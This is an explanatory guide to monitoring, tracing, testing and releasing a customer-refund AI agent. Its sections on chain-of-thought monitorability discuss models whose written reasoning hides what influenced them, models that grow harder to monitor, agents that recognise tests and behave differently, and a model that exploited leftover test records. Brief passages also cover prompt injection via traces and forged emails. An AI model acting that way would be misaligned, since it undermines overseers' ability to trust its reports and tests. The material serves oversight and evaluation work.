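Steps 2 to 8 all have step 1 as their parent because the agent's software calls the model and the tools in turn. The parent column therefore shows which operation contains another, not which one caused it. For example, the model requested the payment in step 6, but the parent of step 7 is still step 1.

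### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If one company's software records a tool call as "action" and another's as "function run", a monitoring program has to recognise both. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project announced in 2019, provides a common format for logs, traces and metrics. On Google Cloud's current platform, agents must send data in this format for developers to use its dashboards and traces.

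OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out common names for what agents do. An agent's run is `invoke_agent`, a model call is usually `chat`, and a tool call is `execute_tool`. The conventions also specify what to record about a run:

| Information | Field | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation, model provider | `gen_ai.operation.name`, `gen_ai.provider.name` | Always |
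| Type of error | `error.type` | If the operation failed |
| Agent version, conversation ID | `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | When available |
| Token counts | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Instructions, messages | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | Only if the developer opts in |

A trace that follows these conventions can omit everything the model read, and does so by default. This protects customers' privacy, but a developer has the text after an incident only if they had already turned on message recording.

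The conventions are still in development, so the names can change. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, and TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, warns developers not to treat the names as final. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes so far. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a dashboard that filters by the old name would miss data recorded under the new one. Another change addressed the use of a separate event for every message, which had made long conversations hard to search.

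OpenTelemetry tells the makers of older recording software to have it keep sending the old names until a developer opts in to the new ones, so that existing systems don't break. For a while, two parts of the same agent may therefore report the same fact under different names. A developer can translate both into one internal set of names before storing the data.

### What to watch, and what looks normal

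Google Cloud advises monitoring agents in production to catch failures and drift, a gradual change in the agent's behaviour. It recommends tracking tool failures, user feedback, the number of reason-act-observe cycles per task, and total response time. *Agent Quality* adds token use, cost per run, the share of runs with an error, the share that end successfully, and how often the agent uses each tool.

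These measures work well for visible failures. In an example from Kartakis and colleagues, a shop's logs show that 15% of users get an error when they ask for similar products. The team adds a better search tool and releases the fix within 48 hours.

Alert thresholds have to fit the agent. One sample alert in *Agent Quality* goes off when the 99th-percentile response time stays above 3 seconds for five minutes. The refund run normally takes 4 seconds, so this alert would go off all day.

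Another sample alert goes off when a helpfulness score falls by 10% in 24 hours. Suppose the refund agent gets 50 ratings a day and 80% are normally good. The share of good ratings would fall by 10%, or 8 points, or more about one day in six by chance. With 1,000 ratings a day, chance would almost never cause a fall that large. A company with few ratings should compare whole weeks, though it will notice real problems later.

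Some harmful runs would not trigger any of these alerts:

| Harmful run | Why the usual measures look normal | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent applies the old 60-day rule. | Every tool works, and the customer is pleased. | Checking each payment against the current policy |
| The agent refunds another customer's order. | The lookup returns a real record. | Comparing the order's owner with the logged-in customer |
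| The agent believes a false damage claim. | The run is quick, and the rating is good. | Inspecting returned shoes and counting claims per customer |
| A reply contains someone else's address. | The victim never sees the conversation. | Comparing addresses in replies with the customer's record |

Customer feedback can even improve as the agent gets worse, because an agent that approves every refund will please nearly everyone who asks for one. Customers may also give the agent bad ratings for refusing a refund, whether or not the refusal was correct.

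*Agent Quality* also recommends having people or another model judge recorded runs on quality measures such as factual accuracy. A judge that sees only the trace would accept the 60-day refund, because the agent followed the rule it retrieved. The judge needs the current policy from a separate source.

For payments, a daily reconciliation is more reliable. Ordinary code takes every refund from the payment system, looks up the order, and rechecks whether the policy allowed the refund and how much the company owed. This would catch the first run in the table, even if the agent's logs were missing or wrong. It would catch the second only if the payment system also stores which customer was logged in, so the code can compare that customer with the order's owner. It would not catch the false damage claim, because the company's records don't show what happened to the shoes.

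### Debugging traces and audit records

Google Cloud recommends keeping a durable record of the agent's actions in a transactional ledger. After the agent completes an important action, such as a payment, it writes a record to a relational database. The database guarantees that each change is saved completely or not at all, and that saved changes survive a crash.

The same guide also describes the traces that its software sends to long-term storage as a durable audit trail for compliance reviews and incident response. A company should not rely on traces alone for this, because a debugging trace and an audit record have different requirements:

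| | Debugging trace | Audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out where a run went wrong | To establish what the company did and who authorised it |
| Contents | Prompts, tool results, written reasoning, durations | Order, amount, customer, agent version, policy version, approver, outcome |
| Coverage | Sometimes a sample of runs | Every action |
| If recording fails | The run can continue | The action should not happen |
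| Useful life | Often days or weeks | As long as customers, banks or regulators may ask about it |

If the company keeps traces for only 10% of successful runs, it has no trace for most of its refunds. A full trace also contains much that an auditor doesn't need and may omit the name of the person who approved the payment in another system.

In Google Cloud's example, the agent writes its record after the payment, so if the software crashes between the two steps, the refund will be missing from the ledger. The payment system can prevent this because it already records each refund before paying, to avoid double payments. It is also a better place for the record than the agent, which could fail to write an entry if someone misled it.

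Google Cloud's *An enterprise guide to multi-agent systems* calls this kind of storage a permanent record of an agent's actions. The database's guarantees protect the record from crashes but not from an administrator who edits or deletes it. To guard against this, the company needs accounts that can add entries but not change them, and preferably a copy that different staff control.

Each entry should include the trace ID so that staff investigating a refund can open the full trace until the company deletes it. After that, they will still have the main facts in the entry.

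### Sampling and retention

Detailed recording costs money and can slow an agent down, so *Agent Quality* suggests tracing every failed run but only, for example, 10% of successful ones. It says this captures the detail needed "to debug every failure", but it does so only for failures that produce an error. If an agent gets 20 refunds wrong in a day, all 20 runs may still end with the status "OK", and a 10% sample would keep traces of about two of them.

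To keep every failed run, software has to hold all of a run's spans until the run ends, because there is no way to tell at the start which runs will fail. Some systems instead choose at the start which runs to keep. OpenTelemetry lists the information that should be available then: the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server. None of these shows whether the run will pay out money. If the refund agent's software waited until the end, it could keep every run that called the refund function and a sample of the runs that answered questions about shoe sizes.

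A small company may not need to sample its runs. If a token takes about 4 bytes and the company stores the whole input of every model call, a refund run takes about 44 kilobytes. At 1,000 runs a day, that is 16 gigabytes a year, which costs very little to store. The company would have more reason to sample if its runs included photos or recordings, or if it had a million runs a day.

Complaints are another reason to keep every trace for a while. *Agent Quality* recommends sending a reviewer the full trace when a user gives a thumbs-down, which works only if the trace still exists. A company could keep all traces for 30 days, then keep only those with errors, complaints or open investigations, plus a random sample of the rest. Google Cloud recommends long-term storage but does not say how long. The right period depends on local law and on how long customers can dispute a payment.

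### Personal data in traces

The refund agent's traces contain names, addresses, complaints and sometimes card numbers that customers type into the chat. *Agent Quality* calls for software that removes personal data before long-term storage. Developers have to apply it to the details attached to spans as well as to the messages, because the guide lists a user's ID among those details.

Removing too much from a trace makes some mistakes impossible to find. If the software replaces every customer number with "removed", a reviewer can't see that the agent fetched another customer's order. A better method is to replace each number with a code that stays the same throughout the trace. The reviewer then sees that customer A7 logged in and the agent fetched customer K2's order, without learning who either of them is. The company can still connect the codes to people if it keeps the key, so it has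 to restrict access to the key and to the traces.

Names and addresses in free text are harder to remove, because filters miss unusual formats. The company can store message text separately from durations, token counts and statuses. After a month, it can delete the text and still use the other data to check whether the agent has become slower or more expensive.

### Whether a trace shows why the agent acted

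*Agent Quality* says traces reveal the "why" by showing how one event led to another. Kartakis and colleagues make almost the same claim, and Google Cloud tells developers to inspect an agent's trajectory if they want to know why it made a decision. Google Cloud's *Observability for AI agent developers* makes the more modest claim that traces help developers identify failed requests, endless loops and delays, all of which a trace records directly.

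A trace doesn't directly record a model's reasons. Suppose a customer writes on day 31, mentions a lawyer, and gets a refund. The trace shows the message, the 30-day rule, the purchase date and the payment, but not whether the model issued the refund because of the threat or because it miscounted the days. *Agent Quality* includes a sample log of an agent rolling a die for a user. The log contains the instructions, the request, the tool call and the result, but no reasoning.

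Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking this reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than checking only actions and final outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on the same research, found that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

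A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave models hints, such as a leaked answer or the user's own opinion, and tested whether monitors could detect when a model had relied on a hint without acknowledging it. Detection depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote its reasoning as text. It depended partly on whether the task's correct answer limits the reasoning that can support it. A refund agent does both kinds of task. It counts the days since a purchase, which anyone can check, and it decides whether to accept a damage claim, for which it could give several plausible reasons.

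*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) collects cases from leading models in which the written reasoning differs from the answer or action that follows. Its partial remedy is to train a model so that its reasoning contains as much information as possible about its output. On three benchmarks, this made the model's safety-related behaviour easier to predict. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't train it this way and depends on the provider to do so.

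Recent evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, and that this control fell with further training after the initial stage. The lack of control was reassuring because it suggested that models would struggle to hide things from a monitor. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that control can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text from other models. The two results suggest that the effect on control depends on the kind of training.

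Wang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found a second problem. Models that predict text better in initial training can solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. The team calls both of its measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that better text prediction correlates strongly with reasoning without written steps.

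Developers have reported that their newest models are harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its past models, but said its reasoning was still legible and informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from the institute's own tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

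An agent's final report also needs checking. A refund agent could tell a customer that the policy forbids a refund when the policy search had failed. The trace is much better evidence than the agent's account because software outside the model recorded the failed search. Code can compare the two and hold any reply that cites the policy after a failed search.

To test a suspected reason, a developer can replay the run from just before the decision, with one detail changed and a stub in place of the payment function. If the model pays in 9 of 10 replays with the sentence about the lawyer and in 1 of 10 without it, the sentence probably influenced the decision, whatever reason the model gave. The developer needs several replays of each version because the model can choose differently each time. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed, a number that controls random choices, but says only that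 reusing it makes the same result more likely. The developer also needs the complete original input and the same version of the model, which the provider may later withdraw.

### Finding the faulty step in a long run

A trace is most helpful when one failure causes another. *Agent Quality* gives the example of an agent that returns a nonsensical answer. Separate logs show a failed search and a failed check on the model's response, but not how the two are connected. The trace shows that the search failed first, a tool then received an empty input, and the tool's bad output led to the nonsensical answer. The guide says this makes the root cause "instantly obvious".

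A mistake is harder to find when it doesn't raise an error. If the refund agent's search returns the old policy at step 3, nothing looks wrong until the payment at step 7, even though the payment function worked correctly. To find the first wrong output, the developer has to compare the steps' outputs with the current policy and the order record, which is easy with eight steps but slow with 200.

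A developer looking for the first wrong step in a 200-step run can save time by starting in the middle. They check the agent's information at step 100, then at step 50 if it is already wrong or step 150 if it is still correct, and so on. Eight checks are enough. The method relies on an error persisting once it has entered the run, so it fails if the agent corrects the mistake and later makes another.

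*Agent Quality* suggests comparing the agent's path with an expected one, or having a second agent review the trace. The reviewing agent should answer specific questions, such as whether the first tool was the right choice and had the correct inputs. An expected path helps with routine refunds, but an unusual request may have several good paths or none that anyone has written down.

A reviewing agent can also raise too many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, it will flag about four in a 200-step run, and a person still has to decide which flagged step, if any, is the real mistake. The trace may contain the text that misled the first agent. If that text includes a hidden instruction to approve everything, the reviewing agent could follow it, so it should have no tools, and a person should check a sample of the runs it clears.

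## Testing, staged release and rollback

Tests can find a mistake such as a wrong refund before a customer does, while traces help a developer explain it afterward. Google Cloud's startup guide divides testing into four layers. Three apply before release, and the fourth continues for as long as the agent is in use.

### The four layers

Google Cloud starts with component tests, which check ordinary code without the model. These tests give each tool valid, invalid and unusual inputs and check how it handles errors and timeouts. Trajectory tests check whether the agent chose the right tools, gave them the right inputs and used the results correctly. Outcome tests check whether the final reply is accurate, complete and suitable in tone. Monitoring then tracks real runs.

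| Layer | Example for the refund agent | Mistake it can catch | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Call the refund function twice for the same item | The function pays twice. | The agent requests a refund for the wrong order. |
| Trajectory | Ask for a refund and inspect the tool calls | The agent pays without looking up the order. | The reply promises the money by Friday. |
| Outcome | Compare the reply and the payment with the correct result | The agent refuses a refund on day 30. | The agent reaches the correct result by luck. |
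| Monitoring | Track tool failures and ratings in real use | The courier changes its date format, and lookups start to fail. | A wrong refund pleases the customer. |

Google Cloud calls the trajectory layer the most critical. Suppose a test customer writes, "I bought these shoes nine days ago," and the agent pays without looking up the order. The claim is true, so the payment and the reply are correct and the outcome test passes. The trajectory test fails because the agent skipped the order lookup. Without that lookup, the agent would also pay a customer who sent the same message 90 days after the purchase.

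Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as the final state of the systems the agent works on, so outcome tests should not rely on the agent's reply alone. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the test has to check the database for the reservation. For a refund, the test has to check the payment system.

### When the expected path is too strict

A golden set is a fixed collection of test cases with expected results. According to *Agent Quality*, a developer using Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can create a case by saving a good session. The agent's reply and tool calls in that session become the expected results. This is quick, but it also saves any mistake the developer overlooked. If the agent used the old 60-day rule in that session, later versions that apply the current rule will fail the test.

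ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* describes three ways to compare tool calls with the expected list. The default, exact matching, requires the same tools and inputs in the same order, with nothing missing or added. In-order matching allows extra calls in between, and any-order matching also ignores the order. The expected path here is a policy search, an order lookup and one refund:

| Tool calls in the test | Acceptable? | Exact | In order | Any order |
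|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy search, order lookup, refund | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Order lookup, policy search, refund | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Policy search, order lookup, check for earlier refunds, refund | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Refund, policy search, order lookup | No | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Policy search, order lookup, refund of another item, refund | No | Fail | Pass | Pass |

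Exact matching rejects two good paths, including one that is safer than the expected path. Any-order matching accepts an agent that pays first and checks afterwards. A developer can instead write a rule that checks only whether the agent had the policy and the purchase date before it paid, and whether the payment system ended up with one refund, for the right item and amount. This rule gives the right result in all five rows.

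Anthropic found that tests that require an exact sequence of steps break too easily, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers did not foresee, so it usually prefers to grade what the agent produced. Its sample refund test still requires three tool calls: an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. The refund run in Google Cloud's guide would fail this test because it has no identity check.

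People can disagree about whether an agent's result is correct. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test after it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the user than the expected one, but the airline might disagree. A company that doesn't want its refund agent to look for loopholes has to say so in the instructions and test whether the agent complies.

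### Building a golden set

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple test tasks based on real failures. Two experts should independently agree on whether an agent has passed each task, and each task should have a known correct solution to show that it is possible. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* lists recorded traces, handwritten cases and synthetic scenarios as sources of test cases.

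The test set needs cases where the agent should not act. If every customer in the set deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everyone gets a perfect score. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in Claude, and had to test it on both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't.

A small test set can reliably show only large differences in an agent's success rate. With 50 equally hard tasks and a true success rate of 90%, the score typically varies by about 4 percentage points by chance. A fall from 90% to 86% may therefore be due to chance, while a fall to 60% almost certainly means that the change being tested broke something.

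The tests can also be wrong. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found unclear tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it was set to match "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model less restrictive agent software, though how much of the rise came from the software is unknown. When an advanced model never passes a task, Anthropic assumes the task is probably faulty. It also reads transcripts before trusting a score.

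Each test also needs to start with reset data. If one test refunds order 1042 and the next tries to refund the same order, the payment system will correctly reject the second refund and the second test will fail.

In 2025, 15 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no test set and relied on comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. The other five built their own test sets. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling the data could take months.

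### Model judges and their biases

A reply is harder to check with code than a payment. One of ADK's measures counts the words a reply shares with the expected reply. "You do qualify for a refund" and "You do not qualify for a refund" differ by one word, so the wrong reply would easily pass the 0.8 threshold in ADK's sample settings.

Many teams use a model judge, a language model that judges a reply against a list of criteria. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 52% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods used one, usually alongside human review. ADK runs the judge several times on the same question and takes the majority verdict. This evens out random variation, but a judge with a consistent bias will make the same mistake each time.

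Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured such biases in five models from 2024 and 2025. For each bias, the judges compared 50 or more pairs of answers that should have tied. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one:

| Judge | Headings and lists over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
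| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People showed much less preference for formatting. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. A developer could therefore raise the refund agent's score by adding bullet points to its replies, without making the agent better.

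*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that models judging two answers overwhelmingly prefer the first one they see, while Soumik found almost no such position bias. But Soumik tested it with two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Two different answers of similar quality would be a harder test. Running each comparison in both orders is still a sensible precaution.

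Judges also tend to favour their own model's answers, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Soumik cites a study in which this bias was not strongly linked to the judge's ability, so a more advanced judge may not remove it. A company can reduce the bias by using a judge from a different developer.

*Agent Quality* recommends asking an LLM judge to choose between replies from an agent's old and new versions, because scores from 1 to 5 are noisy. In its sample prompt, a customer asks about a late order, and both replies say it will arrive by 5 p.m. The prompt tells the judge to compare the replies' correctness but doesn't include the courier's record. Without it, the judge can compare only their style, where Soumik found the strongest bias, and the reply it picks may still be wrong.

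Judges have trouble with tool calls too. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with a program that knew the correct calls. When requests were vague and the judges weren't shown the correct calls, their agreement with the program was only 77 to 82%, whatever the size of the model. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised agreement by at most 0.3 points. Detailed criteria raised it by up to 6.5 points in one pairing of judge and agent model, but the gain was smaller in another and became a loss on hard requests. Part of the gap may come from the program, because one of its four measures compares calls position by position and so penalises valid changes of order. In a check of 120 hard cases, human reviewers agreed with the program's scores 92.7% of the time.

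### Calibrating a judge against people

Google Cloud recommends having experts label a small golden set and adjusting the judge until its scores match theirs. It says this gives human-level accuracy at automated scale. However, a simple agreement rate can make a useless judge look accurate.

Suppose experts label 200 refund conversations and find 20 bad ones. A judge that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

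κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement for this judge is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. A second judge catches 15 of the 20 bad conversations and wrongly flags 9 good ones. It agrees with the experts 93% of the time, only three points more than the first judge, but its kappa is 0.64. The developer should look at the five bad conversations the second judge missed, since approving a wrong refund may do more harm than flagging a good reply.

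In Soumik's tests, the best method was to have the judge score separate criteria, explain its reasoning and repeat the comparison with the answers reversed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, to 71% and a kappa of 0.55. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. Because the gains differ between models, developers have to test each remedy on the judge they plan to use.

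The developer should adjust the judge's instructions using one half of the labelled conversations and measure agreement on the other half. Otherwise, the instructions may fit the labelled conversations but work badly on new ones. Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

### Why one success proves little

An agent that succeeds in a single test may still fail often. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*ᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

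An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time. For agents that deal with customers, Anthropic recommends measuring how often all attempts succeed, because customers expect the agent to work every time.

The attempts have to be repeats of the same task. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth, its average is also 90%, but the chance that a randomly chosen task succeeds eight times in a row is 90%, not 43%. Such an agent has one problem that a developer can fix. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that average pass rates can hide important differences of this kind, so AISI also analyses the transcripts.

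### How well tests predict real use

Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* says that an agent can pass every test and still drift within a week of launch, because customers make requests that nobody wrote a test for. Tests can also miss improvements. The code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests covered single attempts at coding, not the longer tasks on which the model had improved.

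These individual cases don't show how closely test scores usually match results in use. A company can measure this for its own agent by comparing each version's test score with its error rate in a random sample of real runs. The sample has to be separate from the golden set, because a set built from past failures contains mostly hard cases and its pass rate is a poor guide to how the agent handles ordinary requests.

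Google's service can simulate customers and faulty tools so that developers can test more situations. A simulated customer can argue over several messages, and a simulated payment system can time out on demand. But a model playing an angry customer may be more patient, or write more clearly, than a real customer.

An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently. Since 2025, developers have reported signs that some leading models can tell tests from real use. A customer called "Test User" or an order numbered 12345 could suggest to the refund agent that it is being tested. If it then checks orders more carefully than it does for real customers, its test score will be too high, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

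The details of a test can affect the score in other ways too. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records of earlier attempts, which the test software had left in the project's history.

A developer can look for such effects by replaying real requests and comparing the results with those on invented requests of similar difficulty. For the replay, the developer replaces personal details and uses a stub instead of the payment function. A large gap would suggest that the invented requests are unrealistic or that the agent recognises them as tests. Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests may help, but that reasoning can be incomplete, so finding none proves little.

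### From a proposed change to release

Suppose the company decides that, when a parcel arrives late, the 30 days will start on the delivery date. A developer changes the agent's instructions and adds a tool that reads the courier's records. Kartakis and colleagues would put this change through four stages:

1. **Before merging.** The developer submits the change for review. Software runs the component tests, scans for security flaws and runs the golden set, and it blocks the change if the results fall below a threshold. A new team can run the tests by hand and attach the results.
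2. **Staging.** Software installs the agent in a close copy of the production system. The team tests it under heavy load and with the courier's real service, and employees try it as customers.
3. **Sign-off.** The product owner, who is responsible for what the agent should do, approves the release. The company then releases exactly the package it tested.
4. **Canary release.** The new version serves 1% of users while staff watch for problems. The company then increases the share in steps.

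Google's two guides differ on whether a person approves a release. In the startup guide's process, software releases the agent automatically once it passes the tests. In the other guide, Kartakis and colleagues write that this step is almost never fully automatic. Human review adds little when the change is to the agent's greeting, but when it is to who gets a refund, the product owner can notice that the tests encode the wrong rule, which no automatic check would reveal. The product owner should see the failed cases and changed decisions as well as the average score.

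The threshold should allow for results that vary by chance. If 50 tests each pass 98% of the time, all 50 pass only 36% of the time, so a rule that every test must pass would block most good changes. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises the chance that all 50 pass to 94%. But majority voting would also let through an agent that pays the wrong customer in one run out of three, so a single wrong payment should block the release.

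Kartakis and colleagues describe other ways to release a change. A company can keep two complete systems and switch all users from one to the other, which makes it easy to switch back but exposes everyone to the change at once. It can also install the courier tool switched off, then turn it on for selected customers. Patlolla and Nawalgaria write that most teams release agents in stages, but they give no figures.

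### What a canary release can show

A canary release limits the damage from a serious fault. Suppose the new version wrongly pays 20% of requests, at $90 each. With 1,000 requests a day, a full release would lose $18,000 on the first day, while a canary that handles 1% of requests would lose about $180.

It is much less useful for ruling out rare harm. As with human reviews of refunds, 3,000 clean runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 1,000 requests a day, that could still mean one harmful action every day. Small canaries also take a long time to reach 3,000 runs:

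| Share of users | Runs in a week | Highest harmful rate still plausible after a clean week | Days to reach 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 4.2% | 300 |
| 10% | 700 | 0.43% | 30 |
| 50% | 3,500 | 0.09% | 6 |
| 100% | 7,000 | 0.04% | 3 |

These figures assume that staff detect every harmful action. If their checks catch only half, the true rate of harmful actions could still plausibly be about 1 in 500 after 3,000 apparently clean runs. An agent that pays the wrong customer may report no error, so the company has to compare the canary's payments with the policy and the order records.

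Kartakis and colleagues advise monitoring the canary release for prompt injections. But if one message in 1,000 is an attack, a canary that receives ten requests a day will see about one attack every 100 days, so the company has to test the agent with simulated attacks before release.

The team can gather evidence faster by sending a copy of every real request to the new version, with a stub in place of the payment function. It would reach 3,000 runs in three days without putting any money at risk. However, customers never see the new version's replies, so the team can't learn what happens if the new version asks a question.

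### Versions and rollback

If the canary release goes badly, the company returns to the previous version. Kartakis and colleagues advise keeping versions of everything that affects the agent's behaviour: code, prompts, model, tool definitions, memory structures and test sets. Restoring only the code would leave the old agent with new instructions to use a courier tool it doesn't have.

Some parts of an agent are harder to restore than others, although the guides describe rollback as instant. The provider may have withdrawn the old model. The new version may have saved memories in a format that the old one can't read, so before the release the company should make sure that both versions can read both formats. If the new version proposed a refund under the delivery-date rule and the run is still waiting for human approval, the old version should not simply resume it. The software can reject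 the proposal and start again from the customer's request. Rollback also does not recover money that the agent has already paid.

Model judges need fixed versions too. ADK's sample settings name the judge as `gemini-flash-latest`, which suggests the model behind the name changes when Google releases a new one. A lower score could then come from a stricter judge instead of a worse agent. Google says a drop in production scores points to the agent if developers use the same measures before and after launch, but this holds only if the judge also stays the same.

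### Responding to an incident

Kartakis and colleagues set out three steps for a security incident: contain it, investigate it and fix it. Suppose customers discover that the new version accepts a forged courier email as proof of late delivery. The response could go like this:

1. Staff switch off the refund tool, and refund requests wait.
2. Suspicious requests go to human reviewers. They search the traces for other refunds based on courier emails to find out how many customers used the trick and when it started.
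3. A developer turns one of these runs into a test and confirms that the current version fails it. The developer then changes the payment code to accept delivery dates only from the courier's own records.
4. The corrected version goes through the full set of tests and a new canary release before staff turn refunds back on for everyone.

Rolling back would be quicker if only the new version had the fault. If the old version also accepted forged emails, rolling back would not fix the problem, so staff need to try the attack on the old version first.

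The team should check that the new test fails before the fix, because a test that already passes doesn't reproduce the problem. A fix might block only the exact wording of the forged email, so the team should also write several variations and keep some from the developer until the fix is ready. The tests should include a genuine late delivery as well, so that the corrected agent can't pass by refusing every late parcel.

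## Responsible-AI checks

An agent can pass its golden set and still refuse honest customers more often when they write in Spanish. Companies use the term "responsible AI" for checks on unfair treatment, deception, misuse and loss of privacy. They developed many of these checks for chatbots, which only produce text, so the checks cover only part of what an agent does.

### Google's chart of risks and safeguards

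As a starting point, Google Cloud offers a chart that pairs seven risks with safeguards. The examples in the last column apply the chart to the refund agent.

| Risk | Safeguards in the chart | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not perform as intended | Safety attributes, recitation checks, customer feedback channels, content moderation | It refuses a valid refund. |
| Developers or users misuse it | Terms of service, acceptable use policy, safety attributes, privacy restrictions | A customer makes false claims. |
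| It seems to have abilities it lacks | On-screen disclaimers, acceptable use policy, model cards | It offers to speed up a bank transfer. |
| It creates or amplifies social bias | Model evaluations, bias evaluation tools, safety attributes | It doubts customers who write imperfect English. |
| It worsens inequality or causes other economic harm | Responsible-AI guides, acceptable use policy, model monitoring | It demands photos from people without a smartphone. |
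| The company deploys it unsafely | Model evaluations, bias evaluation tools, responsible-AI guides | The company releases it after too few tests. |
| It creates information hazards, such as ungrounded or false statements | Recitation checks, bias evaluation tools, model evaluations | It promises the money by Friday. |

Safety attributes are scores for harmful content such as hate speech, and a content filter can use them to block a reply. A recitation check looks for output that copies existing text at length. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results.

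Some of these pairings are weak. A recitation check would not catch the promise of money by Friday, because the promise isn't copied from anyone's text, but a groundedness check could. A wrongful refusal can be polite and get a good safety score. A model card describes the model before the company connects it to a payment system, so it doesn't show how often the refund agent picks the wrong order. Terms of service bind only the people who accept them. None of the chart's 13 safeguards includes human approval of actions or a way for customers to appeal.

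### Neutrality and parity tests

Kartakis and colleagues recommend testing for specific risks with purpose-built datasets or simulated users. They name two such tests, neutral-point-of-view evaluations and parity evaluations, but define neither.

Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy is to represent the significant views on a subject fairly, without taking sides. To test an agent for this, a developer can write mirrored questions, such as "Why are leather shoes better than synthetic ones?" and "Why are synthetic shoes better than leather ones?", then run each several times and check whether the agent argues eagerly for one side and hedges on the other. The test suits only questions on which reasonable people disagree. If a customer asks for a refund after 60 days and the shop doesn't give them that late, the agent should say no rather than present both sides.

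A parity evaluation compares an agent's results for different groups. Suppose a company checks 1,000 refund decisions, and experts use the policy and order records to work out which customers deserved a refund:

| | English messages | Spanish messages |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 800 | 200 |
| Refunds approved | 640 (80%) | 140 (70%) |
| Customers who deserved a refund | 640 | 160 |
| Of these, approved | 608 (95%) | 136 (85%) |
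| Customers who did not deserve one | 160 | 40 |
| Of these, approved | 32 (20%) | 4 (10%) |

The approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/800 + 0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.5 points, so the true gap is probably between 3 and 17 points.

The gap in approval rates alone doesn't prove unequal treatment. If only two-thirds of the Spanish requests had deserved a refund, an agent with the same error rates in both languages would also have approved 70% of them. The lower rows of the table rule this out, because 80% of customers in each group deserved a refund. The agent wrongly refused 15% of deserving customers who wrote in Spanish and 5% of those who wrote in English. It was also twice as likely to approve an undeserved request if it was written in English.

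When groups differ in the share of their requests that deserve a refund, an agent can't have both equal approval rates and equal error rates unless it decides no better than chance. A company therefore has to choose which to compare. For refunds, error rates make more sense because the policy defines who should get one. When there is no such rule, as in choosing whom to interview for a job, people may disagree about who deserved to succeed, and past decisions used as the standard may be biased.

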